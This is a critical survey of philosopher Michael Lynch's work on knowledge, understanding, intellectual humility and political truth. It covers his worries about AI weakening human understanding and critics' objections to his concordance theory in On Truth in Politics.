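Lynch used another piece of science fiction, "neuromedia", to examine knowledge. Neuromedia is an imagined device that works like a smartphone wired into the brain, so that looking something up feels like remembering it. He presented the idea to philosophers at St Andrews in 2013, published a paper on it in 2014 and opened *The Internet of Us* with it. In a later talk, *How to see past your own perspective and find truth*, he asked whether such a device would make it easier to know what is true. He argued that faster information isn't more reliable, that people would still interpret it differently, and that they might judge it less well because they would have more of it and less time to think.

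In the book he also imagined people relying on neuromedia for generations before the network fails. Losing it would be like losing a sense, because they would have let their other ways of finding things out, such as observation and memory, grow weak.

Lynch worried about a habit he called "Google-knowing", which means taking in ready-made facts from other people and from algorithms. He thought it was useful and didn't want anyone to stop. But understanding something means grasping how or why it is so, and he argued that people have to do some of that work themselves. A student can look up Pythagoras's theorem and know that it is true. If she works through the proof, she can also see why it fails for a triangle without a right angle.

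The best objection comes from a theory that Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They argued that if a man with memory loss writes everything in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories, the notebook is part of his mind. If so, neuromedia would simply give people bigger minds. Lynch was sympathetic to this view when he wrote about privacy. In February 2016, while the FBI was trying to make Apple unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, he published a *Guardian* essay subtitled "Why our smartphones are extensions of ourselves". He seems to treat a phone as part of its owner's self when the police want to search it, but not when the owner uses it to look something up.

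He can hold both views, because his distinction doesn't depend on where the mind ends. Someone who has memorised an encyclopaedia has all its facts in her head but may still understand very little. So storing facts outside the head is not in itself a problem. Lynch has to show that people who do so also stop working things out, which he assumes in the thought experiment but doesn't prove.

### The TED talk

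Lynch gave the talk at the TED conference in Vancouver in 2017, and it has been viewed more than 1.8 million times, according to his CV. He spoke about what he called "knowledge polarization", in which people disagree about facts as well as values. He partly blamed websites that learn what their users like and show them more of it. Valley News connected his idea to the 2016 presidential election, after which Americans no longer seemed to be living in the same reality.

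Lynch welcomed attempts to redesign the websites but thought the underlying problem was human. He said people need to accept that they share one reality, which requires believing in truth, daring to find things out for themselves and having some humility. He considered the familiar argument that nobody can step outside her own perspective, so objective truth is an illusion or doesn't matter. He replied that the difficulty of being certain doesn't make truth impossible. People may never be certain that they aren't dreaming, but they agree that bullets kill and that nobody can fly by flapping their arms.

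He also argued that scepticism about truth leads to despotism. In Orwell's *1984*, a torturer wants his prisoner to accept that whatever the party says is true. Once the prisoner does, he cannot criticise the party, because it can no longer be wrong. This is a good argument against letting the powerful define truth. But Protagoras, whom Lynch was criticising, said that man is the measure of all things, and a dissident could take that to mean she is as good a measure as the party. Lynch's claim that Protagoras's view "inevitably" becomes the party's needs a further premise, perhaps that when people stop appealing to facts, the strongest get their way.

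Some evidence challenges the claim about websites. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that political polarisation had grown fastest among older Americans, who used the internet least. This is evidence against personalised feeds being the main cause, but weaker evidence against Lynch's view that the problem is how people think.

### Arrogance in groups

In the talk, Lynch described humility as seeing your worldview as something that other people's evidence and experience could improve. *Know-it-All Society*, which won him the Orwell Award, is about arrogance. An arrogant person thinks she has everything figured out because this protects her self-esteem, not because the evidence supports it. Lynch argued that groups can share this fault, which he called tribal arrogance. It is harder to notice than ordinary arrogance because it can feel like loyalty. Someone may be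 modest about her own intelligence and still be sure that her side has nothing to learn from the other.

The book's account of conviction helps explain how this happens. Lynch sees a conviction as a belief that has become part of who someone is, so giving it up feels like self-betrayal and criticism of it feels like an insult. He summarised the danger in a September 2019 essay for The Conversation, "Always Sticking to Your Convictions Sounds like a Great Idea but Isn't", which 48 news publications carried, according to his CV. He also argued that people who share political stories online are often expressing outrage when they appear to be passing on information. If he is right, fact-checking alone won't stop false stories from spreading, because accuracy isn't the main reason people share them.

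A critic could object that it is unfair to ask everyone for humility, since a civil-rights campaigner doesn't need to treat a segregationist's worldview as something that could improve her own. Lynch can answer that arrogance depends on why someone refuses to listen, and that the campaigner isn't arrogant if she has heard the case for segregation many times and found it worthless. But this answer makes the charge of arrogance hard to prove, because a group that has weighed the arguments can look much the same from outside as a group that is guarding its pride. Each side will tend to think that it has weighed the arguments and that its opponents are guarding their pride.

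Lynch wrote about fact-checking again in early 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The essay appeared in *Psychology Today* ahead of *On Truth in Politics*, and his other essay there introduced political meaning, an idea from that book. The UConn Department of Philosophy quotes him as calling Meta's decision "a blow against the very idea of fact-checking". That seems too strong, because Meta planned to let users attach corrections to posts instead, which is still a form of fact-checking. Lynch's complaint is more convincing as a defence of professional checkers, who are supposed to follow the evidence whether or not users on both sides agree.

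### Understanding and AI

Lynch now applies the distinction between knowing and understanding to AI. In 2023 and 2024 he gave a lecture called "Truth, AI and the Epistemic Condition" at four universities, including as a keynote in Copenhagen, Valencia and Florida. On his website, Lynch says he is "currently worrying about how AI is undermining human understanding" while he writes a book on the philosopher John Dewey and democracy.

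He gave a fuller argument in October 2025 in "AI, Rights, and Epistemic Agency", a talk at a UConn symposium with scholars from the International University of Rabat. The UConn Humanities Institute released the talk in May 2026 on its podcast *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About AI?* (2025). According to the podcast's summary, Lynch treats the human capacity to make plans, take on projects and reach decisions as a foundation of human rights. People also need what he calls epistemic agency, the capacity to know about the world. Tools such as telescopes can extend that capacity, but Lynch worries that chatbots are becoming more than tools, and that people who use them to know more will understand less.

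Murray (2025), in *AI Across the Atlantic*, reports Lynch's explanation of how this happens. Lynch said that as people come to trust AI without question and let it figure things out for them, they become "less reflective and creative". He concluded, "We know more facts; but we understand less." He used almost the same words about the internet in the TED talk, and they echo the subtitle of his 2016 book, *Knowing More and Understanding Less in the Age of Big Data*.

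The argument needs more support now than it did in 2016. A search engine mostly supplied facts and left people to connect them, so it was easy to say what was missing. A chatbot will also explain why a disease spreads or take a student through a proof, answering her questions as she goes. In the TED talk, Lynch listed some ways people come to understand things, ending with "talking to someone". Talking to a chatbot might serve that purpose quite well. Lynch could reply that hearing an explanation isn't the same as grasping it, and that a student has less reason to make the effort if she can get another explanation whenever she likes. That is plausible, but only evidence can settle whether people behave this way.

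Neither Murray's report nor the podcast summary mentions any studies, but some research offers some support for Lynch's view. According to *AI and the Automation of Intellectual Labour*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer found in 2024 that students who used a chatbot for a scientific inquiry had an easier time but engaged with the subject less deeply. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, office workers who had more confidence in an AI's output said they examined it less critically. The survey is consistent with Lynch's remark about unquestioning trust, but it relies on people's reports of their own thinking. Neither study shows that anyone's understanding declined over the years.

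The most direct test is to let people learn with a chatbot, take it away and see what they can do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse in the exam than students who had never had one. Most of that harm disappeared for students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers. The first result supports Lynch, but the second suggests that the harm comes from letting the chatbot do the work, which people can avoid while still using it. If students taught by chatbots regularly explained new problems better than other students once the chatbots were gone, his general claim would be wrong.

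Warning people against relying on AI may also do harm. Arash Zaghi, an engineer who spoke at the same symposium, argued that the most privileged people already use AI the most, while others who could gain more from it are discouraged from trying it. Zaghi was worried about people who never use AI, whereas Lynch argues against trusting it unquestioningly.

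## On Truth in Politics (2025) and its critics

In *On Truth in Politics: Why Democracy Demands It* (Princeton University Press, 2025), Lynch connects his theory of truth to his writing about public life. He argues in the first half that a democracy has to value truth, and asks in the second what makes a political claim true. He had worked on the material for several years. His 2024 CV lists papers on truth as a democratic value and on bald-faced lies (both 2021) and on memes and political meaning (2022).

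Lynch uses "political proposition" to mean a claim about what society should do, such as that Western countries should admit large numbers of refugees. "The climate is warming" is not a political proposition in this sense, even though people fight over it.

### Why democracy would need truth

Many political thinkers distrust talk of truth because rulers have often claimed to possess it. Plato argued that those who know what is best for society should govern it. In his 2024 article on Rorty, Lynch replied that this doesn't follow from the existence of political truths, borrowing the philosopher David Estlund's retort that knowing more than someone doesn't make you their boss. Lynch thinks people associate truth with tyranny for historical rather than logical reasons.

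His positive argument uses the Twitbookians, who say only what their political allies will approve of and their enemies will condemn. They follow this rule without knowing it, just as most people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. Lynch argues that the rule not only makes progress impossible but also keeps them from respecting one another as people who can weigh reasons. They trade likes and dislikes, which may give someone a motive to *say* a thing but no reason to believe it. They treat opponents as people to manipulate, and they don't respect even themselves as people who can weigh reasons. They might still hold elections, but they lack "democratic politics", which Lynch defines as inclusive and respectful deliberation among free and equal people.

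Walter Horn, a philosopher who reviewed the book for the online magazine *3:16*, objects to that definition. He regards Lynch as a political ally and shares his disgust at lying politicians, but finds the book "completely wrongheaded" about the natures of both truth and democracy. For Horn, democracy is self-government, in which equally treated people make equally weighted choices and the government tries to do what they ask. On this view, if the people are cruel or stupid, their democracy probably will be too, and someone who votes for her sister-in-law to annoy a cousin is still taking part in it. Horn accepts that knowledge helps voters choose sensibly, but argues that it would also help the subjects of a kindly dictator who sometimes took their advice, and that this would not make their country self-governing.

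Lynch's argument relies heavily on his definition. If democratic politics means exchanging reasons respectfully, people who don't care about reasons can't practise it. The book's subtitle suggests a bolder claim, perhaps that a country whose citizens stop caring about truth will eventually lose its elections and its rights. That causal claim would need evidence from actual democracies. Horn finds it somewhat plausible but doesn't think Lynch is arguing for it.

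Besides Rorty, Lynch's main opponent in this half of the book is John Rawls, the most influential American political philosopher of the twentieth century. As Shaliakhina summarises him, Rawls held that in a society with many worldviews, politics should rest on principles that all citizens can accept, not on truth. Lynch had already argued in *True to Life* that liberals can't do without truth, because nobody can care about equal respect without also caring about truth. The Twitbookians illustrate his argument that respecting people means giving them reasons, and that a reason to believe something is a reason to think it true.

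A follower of Rawls could accept most of that. Rawls let citizens go on believing that their religions or philosophies were true, but asked them to justify basic political arrangements to one another in terms that others could reasonably accept. The Twitbookians never try to do this, so Rawls would condemn their society too. He and Lynch disagree about the shared principles themselves. If a whole society accepted an unjust principle, Lynch would say that it had made a mistake about what is true, whereas Rawls would call the principle unreasonable without appealing to truth. It isn't obvious that a citizen who suffers under the principle needs Lynch's criticism as well as Rawls's.

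### Political meaning

Lynch uses the idea of political meaning to explain why real politics has come to resemble the Twitbookians'. The political meaning of a word, object or act is the set of associations that make it signal a political side. It is "all about perception", as he wrote in the *Psychology Today* essay that the UConn Department of Philosophy quotes. In the 2024 article he added that speakers can't opt out of political meaning, because a community's perceptions determine what a remark signals, whatever the speaker intended.

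Lynch's example is a scientist who tells a committee of elected officials that climate change is real. A sceptical member accuses her of playing politics and not knowing what she is talking about. She does know, and whether the climate is changing doesn't depend on anyone's politics. But in the United States, saying that climate change is real signals a political side, and so does saying that she knows it is. Shaliakhina reports another example from the book, the activist Chris Rufo's use of "critical race theory". The phrase names a body of scholarship on racism in law and social institutions. Rufo detached it from that scholarship and helped turn it into a slogan that people could denounce to show which side they were on.

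This makes it hard for experts to settle political arguments, because somebody has to say who the experts are, and that judgement will itself signal a side. Lynch concluded that a society needs an independent political or legal way of deciding whose knowledge to rely on. He insisted that this doesn't make the truth unknowable.

### Between discovery and majority vote

The second half of the book starts with two accounts of political truth that Lynch rejects. Naive realism treats political truths as facts that exist before anyone discovers them, like scientific data. Lynch objects that justice, rights and equality depend on human practices and values in a way that rocks and trees do not. On the opposite account, a political claim is true when the majority endorses it.

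In the 2024 article, Lynch gave two arguments against the view that majorities make political claims true. First, a society might assume, without ever voting on it, that every adult should have a vote. On the majority view, that claim wouldn't be true there, which Lynch finds absurd. Even if a defender of the view doesn't find it absurd, somebody has to decide who may vote before the first vote, so voting can't be the source of *every* political truth. Second, a candidate who promises to abolish the legislature and rule by decree might win a fair election. On the majority view, the voters can't have made a political mistake, because their vote settled what society should do.

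Lynch's alternative is concordance, a term he takes from the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce wrote in 1901 that truth is the "concordance of an abstract statement with the ideal limit" of endless investigation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*). For Lynch, a political proposition is true when it belongs to a vision of social life that "holds together internally but also concords with the facts outside of politics".

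Jeremy Wyatt, a critic of Lynch and his former doctoral student, has given the most detailed account of how this works. In *The elusiveness of concordance*, a talk at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, Wyatt (2026) set out the definition step by step, noting that the book's version is a little more nuanced.

It begins with a framework, a system of well-supported claims available to a responsible community of inquirers. Five features make a framework coherent. Its claims explain and support one another, it reliably predicts which claims people will have good grounds to believe later, and its explanations are simple. It is also complete, meaning that it contains every claim of the relevant kind or that claim's negation, and it is consistent. A framework has these features to a greater or lesser degree, so what matters is how it does on balance. The definition then builds up as follows:

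1. A claim coheres with a framework if adding it would, on balance, make the framework more coherent.
2. A claim is a coherent reason to believe something if it counts in favour of believing it and coheres with some framework.
3. A claim is supercoherent if, at some stage of inquiry, there are coherent reasons to believe it that stay coherent and undefeated through every later stage and improvement of the framework.
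4. A claim is concordant if a framework of supercoherent reasons supports it and those reasons are true.

In *On Truth in Politics*, Lynch argues that a political proposition is true if and only if it is concordant. Concordance requires supercoherence, the lasting coherence that he used for moral truth in 2009, and it also requires that the reasons for the proposition be true. The second requirement ties a political vision to the world outside politics. In an earlier essay, part of The Future of Truth's *Speaking Truth*, Lynch allowed that white supremacists might tell a coherent story about their values. The story still isn't true, because it relies on a false claim about intelligence, which would have to match measurable facts to be true.

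Wyatt's example is the proposition that universities should not run DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) programmes. An opponent of DEI might argue that universities should admit students only for their academic and extracurricular achievements, and defend this reason partly by claiming that school grades measure ability equally well whatever an applicant's background. The proposition is concordant only if some reasons for it survive everything people later learn. If research showed that grades understate the ability of poorer applicants, this defence would fail and the opponent would need a better one. If the defence held up through every later improvement in knowledge, and all the reasons involved were true, the proposition would be true. The same test applies to the opposite proposition, that universities should run such programmes.

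Horn sees no need for a special kind of truth in politics. On his view, "taxes should be lower" makes either a moral claim or a claim about what would benefit people, and either is true if it corresponds to the way the world is. He thinks such claims are hard to settle because of the limits of people's knowledge. He also asks whether a claim could seem true at the end of inquiry, after the best use of every human method, and still be false. Anyone who thinks it could, he argues, should reject theories like Peirce's.

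That last argument is strong for claims about distant galaxies but weaker for claims about what a society should do, since it is hard to say what would make a policy wrong if no reason against it could ever come to light. Another of Horn's criticisms seems to rest on a misreading. He takes Lynch to hold that "the last U.S. Presidential election was rigged" is true or false in the special political way. But the book defines a political proposition as one about what society should do. Whether someone rigged an election is a factual question whose answer has political meaning, like the scientist's testimony about the climate.

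### Wyatt's regress

Wyatt accepts the definition for the sake of argument and asks whether anyone could use it. Suppose a voter wants to find out whether universities should drop their DEI programmes by checking whether the proposition that they should is concordant. She needs supercoherent reasons for it, and at least one of them will be political, such as the principle about admissions. To check that principle, she needs further reasons, and some of those will also be political, such as the claim that admissions officers should consider only whether an applicant will contribute to the university's core mission.

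Now she has to check that these further reasons cohere with a framework, partly by checking that they are consistent with it. According to Wyatt, two claims are consistent if and only if both could be true together, and he thinks Lynch must agree because truth is central to his view of logic. But for a political claim, to be true is to be concordant. So the voter must ask whether her reason about admissions officers could be concordant, and therefore whether there could be supercoherent reasons for *it*, and so on without end. Wyatt concludes that concordance is an "idle wheel" in political inquiry. The voter might find out by some other method that the proposition is true and then infer that it is concordant, but then concordance hasn't helped her.

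Wyatt considers two replies. The first is that the chain might reach reasons that are moral rather than political. This doesn't help, because Lynch gives the same account of moral truth. The second is that the same reasons might recur, so the chain needn't be infinite. If only some recur, Wyatt answers, each step still brings new reasons to check. If all do, the voter has returned to a question she hadn't answered. He compares her to the man in Gottlob Frege's image of a treadmill, who steps upwards and sinks back to where he was.

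Lynch doesn't seem to have answered in print. He could reject Wyatt's account of consistency, since anyone can see that "admissions officers should consider race" contradicts "admissions officers should not consider race" without a theory of what makes either true. But the same regress arises without that account. The fourth step of the definition requires the reasons to be true, and a political reason is true only if it is concordant, so the voter has to apply the definition again to that reason. Facts alone can't end the chain, because facts about universities don't establish what universities *should* do without some principle about what matters.

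Even without a regress, nobody could check a reason against every future improvement in human knowledge. Lynch had more or less conceded this in *Speaking Truth*, where he called truth a distant target that is "difficult to know you've hit".

A definition of truth doesn't have to serve as a test of truth. People who want to know whether it is raining look out of the window rather than inspect the correspondence between a proposition and the weather, and a correspondence theorist needn't worry about that. Some philosophers, though, have tied the test closely to the definition. Brand Blanshard, who defended the coherence theory, argued that coherence could not be a reliable test of truth unless truth consisted in coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* discusses his argument.

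Wyatt's own alternative, deflationism about political truth, doesn't tell voters what to conclude either. On this view, the proposition that universities should not run DEI programmes is true if and only if universities should not run them, so people have to think about universities to find out whether it is true. Wyatt admits that this isn't easy, but it at least directs their attention to the right subject. The real advantage of deflationism is its simplicity. Wyatt wants theories of truth to be as simple as possible, so concordance has to explain something that deflationism cannot.

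Wyatt lists three things that Lynch thinks concordance explains: why political truth can't lie wholly beyond the reach of human reasons, why a claim can have purely political reasons in its favour and still be false, and why political truths depend on human practices. Wyatt expects a deflationist to explain all three with a theory of political reality, without changing the theory of truth. That may only move the problem, because a theory of political reality would have to explain what makes it the case that universities should do one thing and not another. If it explained this by appeal to "whatever lasting and true reasons support", it would be relying on concordance too.

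The regress shows that people can't use Lynch's account as a test, but that alone doesn't refute it. The shorter version of the regress is a more serious objection because it applies to the definition itself. If the truth of each political claim consists partly in the truth of other political claims, and their truth in that of still others, the account never explains where political truth comes from. Lynch could repair this by requiring the factual reasons to be true and the political ones only to be supercoherent. But then two visions of society might include all the same facts, start from different values and both last for ever. If one supported DEI programmes and the other opposed them, both conclusions would be true. Lynch would have to show that at most one such vision can survive, or accept that political truth is relative to a vision.

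### The threats and the remedy

The last chapter applies the theory to present dangers. Lynch calls the first the "grand, shameless lie", in which powerful people keep saying false things to display their strength. Unlike an ordinary lie, it can succeed even if nobody believes it, because what matters is its political meaning, which is that the liar can say it and no one can stop him. Correcting him is therefore of limited use, although it still helps anyone who was taken in.

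The second danger is epistemic colonization, the exclusion of some people's experience from what counts as knowledge. Shaliakhina mentions two of the book's examples, bans on teaching the history of racism and disregard for what poor communities say about their own lives. Here concordance does explain something. A political vision may seem coherent only because objections have been excluded. If hearing the excluded people would defeat the reasons for the vision, it is not supercoherent, however stable it looks to its supporters. They therefore have a reason to listen even when they feel sure.

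Lynch's remedy is heavy investment in what he calls epistemic infrastructure, meaning education that doesn't depend on wealth, independent journalism and responsible use of AI. Shaliakhina finds his diagnosis extremely convincing but complains that the practical proposals remain "mere aspirations". She asks how they could work when governments are deliberately dismantling the institutions he relies on. Her complaint is fair, and Lynch's own account of political meaning strengthens it. If judgements about who is knowledgeable signal political allegiance, decisions about which schools and newspapers deserve public money will too. He has argued that a society needs an independent way to make such decisions, but for his remedy to work, he needs to explain how people who already distrust one another could set one up.

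Other reviewers were warmer. John Capps (2025), reviewing *On Truth in Politics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, found its defence of truth and democracy "all pretty convincing". The book's publicity quotes him as calling it "essential reading", and quotes G. John Ikenberry in *Foreign Affairs* praising Lynch's "eloquent case" for truth as a democratic value.

The journal *Political Theory* reviewed the book together with Linda Zerilli's *A Democratic Theory of Truth*, which offers a useful contrast. Zerilli argues that insisting on objective truth without qualification can silence dissent and is as dangerous for democracy as denying truth. Lynch agrees that appeals to truth have served tyrants but thinks, as he argued in his TED talk, that dissenters need truth to criticise tyrants.

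### Since the book

Lynch discussed the truth about the past in *Truth and History* (Lynch, 2026), a keynote at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference at Waikato on 7 July 2026. He started from two ideas about power. The familiar one is that whoever controls what people know about the past is better able to control the future. The more radical one, which he credits to Orwell, is that whoever controls the present controls the past *itself*. In his abstract, Lynch promises an account of historical truth that "partially validates" the radical version.

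That is surprising, because Lynch has used *1984* to warn against letting a party decide what is true, and his book, according to Horn, treats facts about history as independent of anyone's political preferences. The word "partially" may make the two positions compatible. Nobody can now change how many people died in a battle, but whether the battle was a turning point depends partly on what happens afterwards. Lynch would need to hold that the powerful cannot change the truth of the first kind of claim but have some influence over the second.

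Wyatt presented his objection four days later, on 11 July, at Lynchfest 2026, a conference at the same university. A volume called *Lynch and His Critics* is also being planned.

Lynch says on his website that he is writing his next solo book, *Democracy as a Way of Life: John Dewey's Vision in His Times and Ours*, for Princeton University Press, but he gives no publication date. The book brings him back to his argument with Rorty, who credited Dewey with the idea behind Rorty's slogan about freedom and truth.
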